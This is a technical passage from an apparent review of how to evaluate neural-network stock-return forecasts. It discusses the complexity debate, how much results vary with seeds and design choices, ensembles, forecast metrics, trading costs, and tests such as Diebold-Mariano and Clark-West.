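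Buncic also objected that the original regression had no intercept, the constant that lets a forecast equal the average past return when the predictors are useless. Fallahgoul reports that with an intercept and the other way of averaging, a linear model with just the 15 predictors did substantially better than the large network. According to the seminar slides *Virtue of Complexity* (2025), Kelly and Malamud left the intercept out so that the model would not simply learn the well-known momentum effect. They also note that the average monthly return is close to zero, at 0.007. But Guo and colleagues point out that the regressions used returns divided by their volatility, and these scaled returns average 0.16, which is clearly different from zero.

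In a network with an intercept, a heavy penalty pushes all the output weights towards zero and leaves the average return of the past 12 months as the forecast. Elmore and Strauss (2025), in *Is Complexity Virtuous?*, found a correlation of 97.5% between that average and the forecasts of a heavily penalized network.

Guo and colleagues measure the size of such a network by its effective degrees of freedom,

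$$1 + \sum_j \frac{d_j}{d_j + z}$$

where the *d* are the variances of the features along their main directions. When they chose the penalty from past data alone, the median was 2.5, so a network with 12,000 features behaved like a regression with two or three parameters. Both sides agree that counting features says little about how flexible a penalized network is.

Guo and colleagues also explain why forecast errors fall as networks grow, even when there is nothing to learn. If *P* independent features are all useless and the noise has variance σ², the ridgeless solution adds

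$$\frac{\sigma^2}{P/T - 1}$$

to the expected squared error. With twice as many features as months, this doubles the error. With 1,000 times as many, it adds 0.1%. A forecaster who sees errors fall as features are added may therefore be watching the network do less and less harm.

The table shows annual Sharpe ratios from their 12-month windows. All the networks have 12,000 features.

| Strategy | 1931–1974 | 1975–2020 |
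|---|---|---|
| Holding the market | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Average of the past 12 months | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Network without intercept, penalty 1,000 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Network without intercept, penalty chosen from past data | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Network with intercept, penalty 1,000 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Network with intercept, penalty chosen from past data | 0.53 | 0.34 |

None of the networks beat the market or had a significant alpha after 1974. Guo and colleagues conclude that the networks add nothing to the past average. The past average was a standard benchmark long before this debate, so the complaint about hindsight does not apply to it. Their conclusion is convincing for the networks with an intercept, but less so for the original version with a penalty of 1,000. For that version, allowing for the past average lowers the t-statistic of alpha over the whole period from 3.0 to 1.8, just short of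 the usual threshold.

### Other markets and longer windows

Kılıç tried the same kind of network on eight exchange rates against the dollar. With one set of economic predictors, it beat a no-change forecast significantly for three of them; with another set, it did so only for the yen. A trading strategy based on ten-year windows had a Sharpe ratio of nearly 0.40, but the ratio fell sharply once Kılıç added an intercept, because the network had mostly been capturing each currency's average drift.

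Ranking or pricing many stocks gives a large model more to learn from. Antoine Didisheim, Kelly and others built portfolios from random features of company characteristics and got much higher Sharpe ratios with 360 months of data than with 12. Nagel takes this as a sign that their model was learning something. In the market-timing experiment, the information ratio instead fell from 0.26 with 12 months of data to 0.16 with 60 and 120. Older data may have been less relevant, but a mechanical momentum strategy would also explain the decline.

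*The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (Afsharhajari and Li, 2026) extends the work on many stocks to 432 million candidate features, fitted to 180 months. It compares the usual solution, which gives every feature a small weight, with one that minimizes the sum of the absolute weights and so uses at most 180 features. The sparse portfolio did worse in smaller searches but slightly better in the largest, with a Sharpe ratio of 3.59 against 3.53. That gap is too small to show which method is better, but the results suggest that the rule for picking one perfect fit out of many matters as well as the number of features.

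### Choosing a size in practice

A forecaster who uses random features doesn't have to train the hidden layer but must still search over model settings. Five feature counts, three window lengths and seven penalties make 105 candidates, and the choice of whether to include an intercept doubles that. The number of random draws also counts toward the size of a small network. *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (2025) uses 600 features for a 12-month window and describes several hundred draws as usual.

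Choosing these settings with hindsight can inflate the measured Sharpe ratio. The penalty of 1,000 gave the highest ratio in the original experiment's test years. Over 1931–2020, the network without an intercept had a ratio of 0.46 with that penalty, but 0.35 when Guo and colleagues chose the penalty using only earlier returns. Part of the gap probably arose because they judged each penalty on a single month, and a longer validation period might have led to better choices.

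Refitting a network on returns with the opposite pattern, as Nagel did, and seeing whether its positions change is a more informative test of whether it learned its pattern or had it built in than an honest choice of settings or a good backtest, which do not show this. Running the whole search on returns without any signal would not reveal a built-in pattern either, because built-in momentum earns nothing there on average and looks harmless. For a network with fixed random features, the forecaster can also calculate the weights on past returns directly. If older returns get smaller weights in nearly every month, the average past return and a simple momentum strategy belong among the benchmarks.

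## How much results move with seeds and design choices, and averaging instead of choosing

The ranking of a forecaster's shortlisted networks may change with a different seed or a different division of the data. In the 1990s Blake LeBaron and Andreas Weigend tested this in *Evaluating Neural Network Predictors by Bootstrapping* by training thousands of small networks to forecast the daily trading volume of the New York Stock Exchange. They preferred volume to returns because models can explain about half of the variation in volume.

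LeBaron and Weigend trained 2,523 networks on data covering 6,230 days up to September 1987. For each network, they drew 1,500 cases at random for testing and another 1,500 for validation, and trained on the rest. They also drew the number of hidden units (two to six), the learning rate, the batch size and the starting weights at random. They then trained 697 networks with random settings on a single split.

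LeBaron and Weigend found that scores varied far more across splits of the data than across 697 networks using the same split, and concluded that fine-tuning the networks had little to offer. Much of the variation across splits affects every model, though, because some test sets are harder than others. Across splits, the network's score had a correlation of 0.936 with the score of a linear regression on the same split. The split therefore matters more for judging how good a network is than for comparing it with another model. Even so, a network could score a few percent better or worse than the regression depending on the split.

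On average, the network and the regression performed almost equally. The network's unexplained variance was 0.996 times the regression's, and its squared errors were 1.003 times as large. LeBaron and Weigend had hoped to find nonlinear patterns, but they stopped training each network when its validation error was lowest, which probably kept the networks close to linear. Training starts from small weights, and while the weights are small, the smooth hidden units respond almost in proportion to their inputs.

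LeBaron and Weigend drew their test days at random, so most of the test days lay between training days. A forecaster who tests on later years also faces changes in the market, so the effect of the data is probably larger than they measured.

### Seeds and reruns

Returns are much harder to forecast than volume, and results for returns depend heavily on the seed. *Trained, Frozen, or Absent* compares eleven designs, some with a simulated quantum circuit, for ranking 2,000 Tokyo stocks. Over 500 test days, the standard deviation of a design's Sharpe ratio across five seeds ranged from 0.13 to 0.61, depending on the design. The gap between the best and worst designs, each averaged over its seeds, was 0.60. The period mattered even more. In one block of 125 test days, 51 of the 55 combinations of design and seed lost money, and in the next block 52 made money.

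The researchers also ran their networks twice. They produced their first results in September 2026 with code versions they never saved. When the saved code gave different networks, they ran everything again in November. The Sharpe ratios from the two runs had a correlation of only 0.40 to 0.82, depending on the design, although the seeds and test blocks were the same. On a separate 135-day test, one design came first in one run and sixth in the other. Nobody recorded how the September code differed, so chance in training may not explain all of the differences between the runs.

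One comparison did give a consistent result across both runs. Training the quantum circuit, instead of leaving it at its random starting values, changed the Sharpe ratio by less than 0.03 each time. The two versions used the same seeds, training examples and starting weights, so they shared most of their random variation. A forecaster can compare two designs in the same way by running both with each seed.

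The study also estimated how often the design that did best on one part of the data would fall below the median on the rest. For Tokyo the figure was 58%. The same calculation gave about 53% for random strategies, give or take four points, so choosing the best design was probably useless rather than harmful. For US stocks the figure was 15%, so choosing did help there, though only to find the designs that lost less.

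Fixing the seed does not always make a result repeatable. *Beyond Model Capacity* (2026) describes networks that learned to manage a portfolio by trial and error. Repeated runs with one seed, on the same machine, gave test returns from 83% below the benchmark to 307% above it, covering 70% of the range across 100 different seeds. Graphics processors can add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the last digits through rounding, and these differences can grow over 1,200 rounds of training. Forcing a fixed order makes a run repeatable but slower, and the resulting network may still be a lucky or unlucky one.

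### Standard errors for a network's forecast

Changing the seed shows how much a forecast depends on chance in training, but not how much it would have changed if markets had taken a different course. Liao, Neuhierl and colleagues (2025), in *The Uncertainty of Machine Learning Predictions in Asset Pricing*, derive a standard error for this second part. They show that with enough data, the error in a network's forecast *ẑ* of a portfolio's true expected return *z* is approximately

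$$\hat z - z \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} B_{t-1}\,\big(f_t - E[f_t]\big)$$

Here *T* is the number of months, *f* stands for the shocks that move many stocks together, and *B* measures how strongly those shocks affect the forecast. Noise specific to one company averages out across thousands of stocks, but each month has only one draw of the common shocks, so the error shrinks with the number of months, not the number of stocks. Treating the stocks as independent greatly understates the error.

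The standard error formula is the same for networks and simpler methods, so a forecaster can calculate the standard error from, say, a regression on sine and cosine curves and use it for a network. The other option is a bootstrap, which resamples the history many times and trains the existing network for a few more steps on each sample, rather than retraining it from scratch. Liao and colleagues assume that the network does not have too many parameters for its data, so their method does not cover the very large networks of Kelly and colleagues. Where the method applies, good candidates share most of their error, which neither choosing among them nor averaging them will remove.

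The uncertainty also affects Sharpe ratios. In *Sharpe Ratio Inference after Machine Learning*, Barendse and Cheng (2026) use each forecasting method to estimate the Sharpe ratio that a trading rule would have if the investor knew the true expected returns given the inputs. They then correct for the errors in the forecasts. In the setting of Gu and colleagues, the best long-short portfolios still beat the market significantly after the correction, but no strategy for timing the market did. The correction changed the Sharpe ratios little, but it made some confidence intervals much wider, especially for very flexible models, and others narrower. This is good evidence that the inputs are useful, but the returns of an investor who trades on one particular network also depend on that network's errors.

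### More than a thousand designs

A standard error describes how much a result would vary with new data. *Non-Standard Errors* (Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "non-standard error" for the variation that arises when researchers analyze the same data in different ways. *Design Choices, Machine Learning, And The Cross-section Of Stock Returns* (Chen, Hanauer and Kalsbach, 2024) found that the non-standard error was 59% larger than the standard error for the 1,056 models in Robeco's summary. If the two are independent, a confidence interval that allows for both has to be nearly twice as wide as usual (√(1 + 1.59²) = 1.88).

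Each model pairs one of eleven algorithms with one of 96 combinations of six other design choices. The algorithms are two linear methods, two methods based on decision trees, five networks with one to five hidden layers, an average of the five networks, and an average of all the nonlinear methods. A dollar invested in 1987 grew to $2,652 by 2021 with the best design and shrank to $0.94 with the worst. These results, quoted in Quantpedia's *Design Choices in ML and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, are before trading costs.

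The most influential choice was whether a model could use a signal before researchers had published it. Restricting models to published signals lowered the average return by 0.52 percentage points a month. The best design had no such restriction, so it relied on signals that an investor in 1987 might not have known about. Part of the non-standard error therefore comes from hindsight rather than from choices between equally reasonable designs. Models trained on an expanding window earned 0.20 percentage points a month more than those trained on a rolling one. Results also depended on the algorithm, the return to forecast, and whether the model forecast a number or a category such as "outperformer". Dropping weak signals beforehand and changing which stocks the model trained on made little difference.

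Nonlinear models, including the networks, significantly beat ordinary linear regression only when they forecast returns in excess of the market's, forecast numbers instead of categories, or used an expanding training window. The first condition makes sense for ranking stocks, because a flexible model might otherwise fit the market's own movements.

Vaibhav Lalwani, Vedprakash Meshram and Varun Jindal varied other choices, mostly about which stocks to include and how to weight them. Quantpedia's *The Impact of Methodological Choices on Machine Learning Portfolios* quotes their results for 1,152 strategies. Including very small companies and weighting all stocks equally raised returns the most, and equal weighting also made results vary more. Longer training windows raised the networks' average monthly return from 0.87% to 1.41%, but raised that of boosted trees only from 1.41% to 1.45%. The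 networks needed at least 15 years of data to match the trees' returns with five. Chen, Hanauer and Kalsbach report that the non-standard error in Lalwani, Meshram and Jindal's study was 1.99 times the standard error for portfolios weighted by company size.

Very small companies are expensive to trade, so some of these choices matter less to a real investor. In a 2025 study, Mikheil Esakia and Felix Goltz compared a three-layer network with a penalized linear regression under increasingly realistic conditions. Rubesam summarizes it in *What Drives the Performance of Machine Learning Factor Strategies?*. The network with 94 company characteristics earned 3.63% a month under the usual academic assumptions. This fell to 0.79% after Esakia and Goltz removed the smallest companies, used each characteristic only once it was public, and charged trading costs. Under those conditions, the network's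 lead over the regression was significant only at the 10% level. With only a few well-known characteristics, the lead was not significant even at that level.

### The variance of an average

If the ranking depends so much on the seed and on arbitrary choices, a forecaster can stop trying to pick the winner and average the candidates' forecasts instead. Such a group of networks is called an ensemble. Suppose that *M* forecasts have errors with the same variance σ², and that every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is the sum of *M* variances and *M*(*M* − 1) covariances, divided by *M*²:

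$$\text{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{M\sigma^2 + M(M-1)\rho\sigma^2}{M^2} = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}\right)$$

With ten seeds and a correlation of 0.5, the variance is σ²(0.5 + 0.05) = 0.55σ², which is 45% lower than for a single network. The typical error is 26% lower. The table gives the typical error of the average as a share of a single network's.

| Networks averaged | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
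|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.95 |

A correlation of 0.5 means that half of the error variance comes from things all the networks share, such as their training data, and adding more seeds can't reduce that half.

The errors in the formula are differences between a forecast and the true expected return. Averaging forecasts does not reduce the unpredictable part of returns, which is the same whichever network makes the forecast. Danning Li (2026), in *Diversification Across Predictors*, overlooks this in an example where averaging 30 independent forecasts raises R² from 2% to 38%. That would require the noise in the returns to differ between models.

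Li's experiments show much smaller gains from averaging. Li tested forecasts for 300 large Chinese companies from 2017 to 2020 and scored them by their average daily rank correlation with returns. A single network scored 0.053, and an average of 50 networks scored 0.055. Averaging 50 models of different kinds (linear regressions, networks and decision trees) gave 0.060. Mixing kinds of model probably helped because linear models all miss the same nonlinear patterns, while networks tend to fit noise. But boosted trees alone scored 0.059, and four years of data from one market are too little to show whether so small a difference is real.

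Most of the benefit of averaging comes from the first few models. In Li's tests, going from two models to ten raised the score by 0.0075, while going from 20 to 50 raised it by only 0.0005. *Deep Learning in Asset Pricing* (2019) averages nine networks and reports that adding more had no effect. For a network trading futures, *End-to-End Parametric Portfolio Policies for Cross-Asset Futures Timing* (2026) found that three seeds were enough, and that averaging them was the only refinement that reliably helped.

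Averaging helps little when the networks are nearly alike. Sitaula and Opitz averaged the forecasts from ten seeds of a network that predicted the level of the S&P 500. The seeds' typical errors ranged from 53.2 to 54.4 index points, with a mean of 53.97, and the averaged forecast's error was only 0.26 points below that mean.

Gu and colleagues averaged only over seeds when comparing network depths, while Chen, Hanauer and Kalsbach also averaged across architectures. Their two ensembles had higher average and median returns across designs than any of the nine single algorithms.

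### Equal or estimated weights

An average does not have to treat all its members equally. For two forecasts with error standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the weight on the first that minimizes the variance is

$$w_1 = \frac{\sigma_2^2 - \rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

Suppose the standard deviations are 1 and 1.1, and the correlation is 0.9. The formula puts 96% of the weight on the better network, which gives a variance of 1.00, compared with 1.05 for equal weights. If the forecaster mixes up the two networks, 96% goes to the worse one and the variance is 1.19. The possible loss is three times the possible gain, so the forecaster would have to identify the better network three times out of four to break even. With returns, a forecaster can rarely do that from the validation period when two networks are this similar. Li uses equal weights for this reason.

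Picking one network is the extreme case of weighting, with a weight of one on the winner and zero on the rest. Weights estimated on the validation period fall between that and an equal average, and they too favor networks that were lucky in that period.

### What averaging does to selection bias

Suppose ten designs are equally good and their validation Sharpe ratios differ only by luck. Some of that luck is shared by all seeds of a design, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the rest varies from seed to seed, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The forecaster trains ten seeds of each design. The table shows how much the resulting record overstates true performance on average. It treats the Sharpe ratio of an average of several networks as the average of their Sharpe ratios, which is roughly right if the networks make similar trades.

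| Procedure | Expected selection bias |
|---|---|
| Keep the best of all 100 networks | about 0.55 |
| Train one seed of each design and keep the best | 0.34 |
| Average ten seeds of each design, then keep the best design | 0.18 |
| Average all 100 networks | 0 |

Averaging over seeds cancels much of the luck that separates the candidates, so the winner benefits less from it, but the luck specific to each design remains. Averaging all 100 of these networks removes the bias from choosing among them, although deciding which designs to include can still introduce bias.

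Building an ensemble can involve many decisions. Li's has 20 linear models, 15 networks and 15 decision trees, each trained on a random sample 87.89% as large as the original data. Such a precise figure suggests that someone tuned it. Li also compared ensembles of different composition on the test years, and the full version performed best. The decision to average can also come from test results, for example if a forecaster chooses it after reading Chen, Hanauer and Kalsbach and then tests an ensemble on the same years.

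Averaging can still do much better than choosing a single winner. *Evolve on the Host, Predict on the Edge* (2026) used an automated search to find networks, with 60 separate groups of candidates. An average of each group's best network returned 30.1% after costs from 2022 to 2024, while the network with the best score overall returned 1.0%.

### When one network is better

Averaging can make forecasts worse if the candidates differ enough in skill. If two networks' errors have a correlation of 0.5, their equal-weighted average beats the better network only when the other's typical error is less than 30% larger. At a correlation of 0.9, the limit falls to 5%. In *End-to-End Parametric Portfolio Policies for Cross-Asset Futures Timing*, combining two types of network whose returns were positively correlated tended to give a result between those of the two types alone. A forecaster with good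 evidence that one network is much better should use it alone.

Another reason to use a single network is that ten seeds take ten times as much computing at every refit. A single network is also easier to examine and explain. An investor who wants to know why the ensemble's forecast for a stock was high may find that its members' forecasts were high for different reasons.

An ensemble can also include networks whose training failed. A network that gives every stock the same forecast doesn't change how the ensemble ranks stocks, but one with extreme forecasts can dominate the average. If nine networks' forecasts typically differ between stocks by 0.5 percentage points and the tenth's differ by 10, the tenth contributes 1 percentage point to the differences in the average, while the other nine together contribute at most 0.45. Averaging the networks' rankings instead of their raw forecasts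 limits this damage.

Li instead drops any model whose validation score is more than 1.5 standard deviations below the group's average. This is a mild form of choosing. If all 50 models were equally good and their scores followed a bell curve, the rule would remove about three of them through bad luck alone, which would hardly affect an average of 50.

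## Measuring forecasts and comparing two networks

A forecaster needs a score to drop a weak network or pick the best one, and different scores can rank the same networks differently. Suppose a forecaster has two networks that each forecast the returns of four stocks. Each month the forecaster buys the stock with the highest forecast and sells short the one with the lowest.

| | Actual return | Network A's forecast | Network B's forecast |
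|---|---|---|---|
| Stock 1 | +4% | +0.5% | +7% |
| Stock 2 | +1% | +1% | +5% |
| Stock 3 | −1% | −1% | +3% |
| Stock 4 | −4% | −0.5% | +1% |

| Measure | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared errors | 24.5 | 66 |
| R² against a forecast of zero | 28% | −94% |
| Direction correct | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Rank correlation with returns | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Profit from the two positions | 2% | 8% |

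Network A has much smaller errors and correctly predicts the direction of every return, but trading on B's forecasts earns four times as much. B's forecasts are three to five percentage points too high for every stock, which greatly increases its squared error but does not affect how it ranks the stocks.

### Conflicts in published results

In tests by Gu and colleagues, the three-layer network had the highest monthly R², but the four-layer network had the highest Sharpe ratio for portfolios weighted by company size (1.35, against 1.20 for the three-layer network). Boosted trees had a slightly higher R² than the one-layer network (0.34% against 0.33%) but a much lower Sharpe ratio (0.81 against 1.17).

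Peng and Wang point out that multiplying every forecast by 100 leaves a ranked portfolio unchanged but makes R² far worse. They therefore drop the most extreme 5% of forecasts and rescale the rest before calculating it. Even this adjusted R² can rank networks differently from the Sharpe ratio. Among their deep networks without shortcuts, the plain design had twice the R² of the tailored one (0.18% against 0.09%) but a slightly lower Sharpe ratio (0.82 against 0.89). Peng and Wang also chose the scale that best fitted the test returns, so an investor could not have achieved the adjusted R² at the time.

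The share of forecasts that get the direction right is easy to understand, but it counts a gain of 0.1% the same as one of 10%. If the market rises in 60% of months, always predicting a rise is right 60% of the time. *Trained, Frozen, or Absent* cites a study in which forecasts got the direction right 73.3% of the time, but trading on them, at 471 trades a year, lost money after costs.

Rank correlation comes closer to what a long-short investor needs. On each date, the forecaster ranks the stocks by forecast and by later return and calculates the correlation between the two rankings, then averages the correlations over all dates. But this measure counts every stock, while the portfolio holds only those at the top and bottom of the forecast ranking. *Trained, Frozen, or Absent* rescored nine models from an earlier study by the same researchers, using 241 days of returns. The model with the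 lowest rank correlation (0.0016) had the highest Sharpe ratio (1.80), and the model with the highest rank correlation (0.0148) lost money. Luck could explain much of this, since the 95% confidence interval for the Sharpe ratio of 1.80 ran from −0.03 to 3.79.

A forecaster who looks at all these measures and reports the most flattering one is searching over measures as well as networks, so it is best to choose the measure before seeing any results.

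### The benchmark behind R²

If Gu and colleagues had measured R² against each stock's historical mean return instead of zero, the monthly R² of every method would have risen by about three percentage points. For a linear regression on three company characteristics, it would have risen from 0.16% to 3.74%.

The forecasts are the same in both cases, but the historical mean is a poor benchmark for single stocks. For a stock with a monthly volatility of 11.5%, a five-year average return has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, several times the typical expected return. If the historical mean's squared errors are a fraction *x* larger than those of a zero forecast, then

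$$R^2_{\text{mean}} = 1 - \frac{1 - R^2_{\text{zero}}}{1+x}$$

The regression's two figures imply that *x* is about 3.7%. Forecasting zero for every stock would therefore give an R² of about 3.6% against the historical mean, nine times the best network's R² of 0.40% against a forecast of zero.

Changing the benchmark does not change the ranking of networks tested on the same data, because it changes the denominator equally for all of them. It does affect comparisons between studies. Lai's 4.5% for two-layer networks is measured against each stock's average past return, so it is not comparable with the 0.40% of Gu and colleagues. Gu and colleagues consider the historical mean a sensible benchmark for the whole market, whose average return is easier to estimate.

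### Accuracy and profit in small recurrent networks

*Forecast Accuracy Is Not Trading Profit* (Chang and Lyu, 2026) compared eight types of model on four groups of 50 medium-sized US companies, with 2022, 2023 and 2024 as test years. For one type, an automated search designed small recurrent networks, which read the days in order. Each strategy bought the ten stocks with the highest forecasts for the next day, sold short the ten with the lowest, and paid half the gap between buying and selling prices on every trade.

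| Model | Correlation of forecasts with returns | Average yearly return after costs | Sharpe ratio after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small recurrent networks from the search | 0.0106 | 11.02% | 0.74 |
| PatchTST | 0.0069 | −1.55% | 0.12 |
| DLinear | 0.0067 | 2.75% | 0.42 |
| iTransformer | 0.0046 | −0.29% | 0.17 |
| LSTM, a standard recurrent network | 0.0035 | −5.62% | −0.15 |
| TimeMixer | 0.0032 | 4.09% | 0.43 |
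| GRU, another recurrent network | 0.0024 | −4.56% | −0.10 |
| DeformTime | −0.0019 | −5.61% | −0.19 |

The small networks came first on every measure, but the order of the others depended on the measure. PatchTST had the second-highest correlation but lost money, while TimeMixer was sixth by correlation and second by return. The correlations are tiny, and each would have a standard error of about 0.0026 even if all of the roughly 150,000 forecasts were independent, so much of the order in the middle of the table could be luck.

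The trading rule also affected the results, because a strategy changed its holdings only when its ten highest forecasts were all positive and its ten lowest all negative. Adding one percentage point to every forecast would leave the correlation unchanged but could stop the strategy from trading. The small networks met the condition least often, so trading costs reduced their returns by 0.44 percentage points a year, compared with about 4.5 points for the LSTM and GRU.

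In a separate test on 50 companies, Chang and Lyu trained one small network on all the stocks instead of one for each stock. For 2023, this cut squared error by 3.7% and turned a 4% loss into a 30% gain. For 2022, it cut squared error by 2.0% but raised the return only from 10.5% to 12.7%. An improvement in accuracy can therefore raise returns by very different amounts in different years.

### Trading costs

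The return after costs is roughly

$$r_{\text{net}} = r_{\text{gross}} - c \times \text{turnover}$$

where turnover is the amount traded as a share of the portfolio and *c* is the cost per dollar traded. *Do Candlestick Charts Suffice?* (2026) shows how costs can reverse a ranking. It reports Sharpe ratios for two strategies at several cost levels, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point):

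| Cost per trade | Long-short strategy | Other strategy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.37 | 1.40 |
| 5 basis points | 2.48 | 1.17 |
| 10 basis points | 1.59 | 0.95 |
| 15 basis points | 0.69 | 0.73 |

Trading costs do not always change how networks rank. In *Interpretable Deep Learning for Stock Returns* (2025), the settings that did best before costs also did best after costs. The plain network traded the least but had the lowest Sharpe ratio even before costs.

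*The Expected Returns on Machine-Learning Strategies*, by Azevedo, Hoegner and Velikov, estimates trading costs from actual gaps between buying and selling prices. From 2005 to 2021, these costs reduced the monthly returns of nine long-short strategies by 0.19 to 0.27 percentage points and their Sharpe ratios by about 15% on average. Among the feed-forward networks, the one with five layers had the highest return after costs (0.90% a month, against 0.76% for three layers), but the one with three layers had the highest Sharpe ratio (0.59, against 0.58 for five). Each ratio has a standard error of about 0.24 over the 17 years, so the two Sharpe ratios are effectively tied. Costs had little effect on the ranking of these networks because they all traded about equally often.

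Trading less does not always raise net returns. Azevedo and colleagues found that holding stocks for two months instead of one nearly halved turnover and raised net returns by 0.07 percentage points a month on average. Keeping each stock until it left the top or bottom fifth of the ranking cut costs by 56% but lowered net returns by 0.13 points, because the strategies missed some short-lived gains.

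If costs are uncertain, a forecaster can report the break-even cost, at which the profit falls to zero. In *Trained, Frozen, or Absent*, the model with a Sharpe ratio of 1.80 replaced 24% of its holdings every day, and its break-even cost was only 7.4 basis points. Jensen, Kelly and colleagues (2023) argue in *Machine Learning and the Implementable Efficient Frontier* that forecasts made without regard to costs rely too much on short-lived signals. They propose judging strategies by their return after costs at each level of risk. This comparison is the most relevant for an investor who intends to trade, though it depends on a good estimate of the costs.

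### The Diebold-Mariano test

Once a forecaster has fixed two forecasts and a measure, a test can show whether the gap between them is larger than chance would explain. Diebold and Mariano (1991), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy I*, proposed the standard one. For squared errors, the forecaster calculates the difference in each period and divides the average by its standard error:

$$d_t = e_{A,t}^2 - e_{B,t}^2, \qquad DM = \frac{\bar d}{\text{standard error of } \bar d}$$

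A positive value favors forecast B. If the two forecasts are equally accurate, the statistic approximately follows a standard normal distribution in large samples. The test also works with other measures of loss, and the forecast errors do not have to be normal or independent of each other.

The standard error has to allow for neighboring differences that resemble each other. The usual formula, from Whitney Newey and Kenneth West, which *Test-Time Adaptation for Non-stationary Time Series* (2026) sets out, is

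$$\text{standard error}^2 = \frac{1}{T}\Big(\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{h=1}^{q}\Big(1-\frac{h}{q+1}\Big)\gamma_h\Big)$$

where γ₀ is the variance of *d* and γₕ its covariance with its own value *h* periods earlier. A common rule for the number of lags *q* gives four for 120 months.

Suppose two networks, A and B, forecast the market's return for 120 months. The mean squared return is 20 (in squared percentage points), and B's squared errors are lower than A's by 0.3 on average, a lead of 1.5 percentage points in R². The monthly differences in squared error have a standard deviation of 5 and a correlation of 0.2 between neighboring months, with no correlation at longer lags. If the months were independent, the standard error of the average difference would be 5/√120 = 0.456. The correlation multiplies it by √(1 + 2 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 1.149, which gives 0.524. The test statistic is 0.3/0.524 = 0.57, with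 a two-sided p-value of 0.57. With the same average lead, the statistic would reach 1.96 only after about 117 years.

The test also rejects a little too often in small samples, so forecasters often shrink the test statistic. The usual correction barely changes it for 120 one-month forecasts but reduces it by about 10% if each of the 120 forecasts covers 12 months.

A high p-value does not show that two forecasts are equally good. Sitaula and Opitz compared two averages of recurrent networks' forecasts with a simple forecast that tomorrow's S&P 500 level will equal today's. The simple forecast had slightly smaller errors over 966 days, and the test statistics for the differences were 1.35 and 1.15. They conclude that the test had too little power to show a meaningful difference.

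A forecaster can also apply the test to the returns of two strategies, but the test then compares their average returns, not their Sharpe ratios. For one pair of networks in *Trained, Frozen, or Absent*, this test gave a p-value of 0.16, while a direct test of the Sharpe ratios gave 0.046.

### Thousands of stocks at once

Because stocks move together, Gu and colleagues first average the differences across all *n* stocks in each month:

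$$d_t = \frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{i=1}^{n_t}\left(e_{A,i,t}^2 - e_{B,i,t}^2\right)$$

They then apply the test to the monthly averages, so thirty years of returns on thousands of stocks become 360 observations. Chen and Wang (2026), who study language models that trade in *The Price of Thought*, made 808,800 forecasts but had only 241 daily differences in return to test. Extra seeds do not add observations either. *Regime-Gated Residual Mixture-of-Experts for Cross-Sectional Volatility Forecasting* (2026) averages the differences over seeds before testing them.

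These are the statistics of Gu and colleagues for their five networks. Positive numbers favor the network named at the top of the column.

| | Two layers | Three layers | Four layers | Five layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Two layers | | 0.32 | −0.03 | −0.88 |
| Three layers | | | −0.32 | −0.92 |
| Four layers | | | | −1.04 |

None of the test statistics is close to 1.96. The largest is for the four-layer network against the five-layer one, although their R² values differ by only about 0.03 percentage points, less than half the gap between the one- and three-layer networks. The errors of the four- and five-layer networks probably rise and fall together more closely, which makes a small gap easier to detect.

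### When a network contains its benchmark

A network forecasts zero when its output weights and constant are all zero. A ReLU network can also reproduce a linear regression on the same inputs, because two ReLU units with opposite weights can produce any straight line. A benchmark that forecasts zero or uses such a regression is therefore a special case of the network, which creates two problems for the Diebold-Mariano test.

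Suppose returns are unpredictable, with a standard deviation of 4.5%, and the network's forecasts are typically 0.5% away from zero because it has fitted some noise. Its mean squared error is 20.25 + 0.25 = 20.5, compared with 20.25 for the benchmark, which always forecasts zero. The test therefore favors the benchmark, although the network would match it if training had found the right weights. With ever more training data, the two forecasts would become identical. According to a discussion of *DMARIANO*, a program for running the test, the average difference and its standard error would then both shrink to zero, and the usual normal distribution would no longer apply.

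Todd Clark and Kenneth West proposed a correction in 2007 that adds back the noise from the extra parameters. With *b* for the benchmark's forecast and *f* for the network's, the forecaster averages

$$c_t = (r_t-b_t)^2 - (r_t-f_t)^2 + (b_t-f_t)^2 = 2\,(r_t-b_t)(f_t-b_t)$$

and divides by the standard error as before. The test is one-sided, so the 5% threshold is about 1.645. Against a forecast of zero, *c* is simply 2*rf*. The test then asks whether an investor who took positions in proportion to the forecasts would have made money before costs.

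A network can pass the Clark-West test and still forecast worse than its benchmark. If 2*rf* averages 0.20 and *f*² averages 0.25, the Clark-West average is positive, but the network's mean squared error is 0.05 higher than that of a zero forecast. The network's forecasts contain useful information but are too large.

In 2006, Raffaella Giacomini and Halbert White proposed a test of which method, including its estimation errors, can be expected to forecast better with the amount of training data it actually has. If the training window has a fixed length, the estimation errors never disappear, so the test remains valid even when one model contains the other. The simplest form of the statistic is the same as Diebold and Mariano's. Another form tests whether something known beforehand, such as last month's volatility, predicts which forecast will be better next month. If it does, the forecaster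 could switch between them. The theory does not cover training windows that keep growing, like the one Gu and colleagues used.

The Clark-West test suits a researcher who wants to know whether the inputs contain any information about returns, and the Giacomini-White test suits an investor choosing between two forecasting methods. Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, stresses that the Diebold-Mariano test was meant for comparing forecasts, not models.

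### Pairs chosen after a search

The p-values of all these tests assume that the forecaster chose the two networks before seeing the results. Suppose five networks are equally good and their scores have independent errors of the same size. A test of any two networks chosen in advance gives a statistic beyond ±1.96 about 5% of the time. If the forecaster instead tests the two with the best and worst scores, this happens about 29% of the time.

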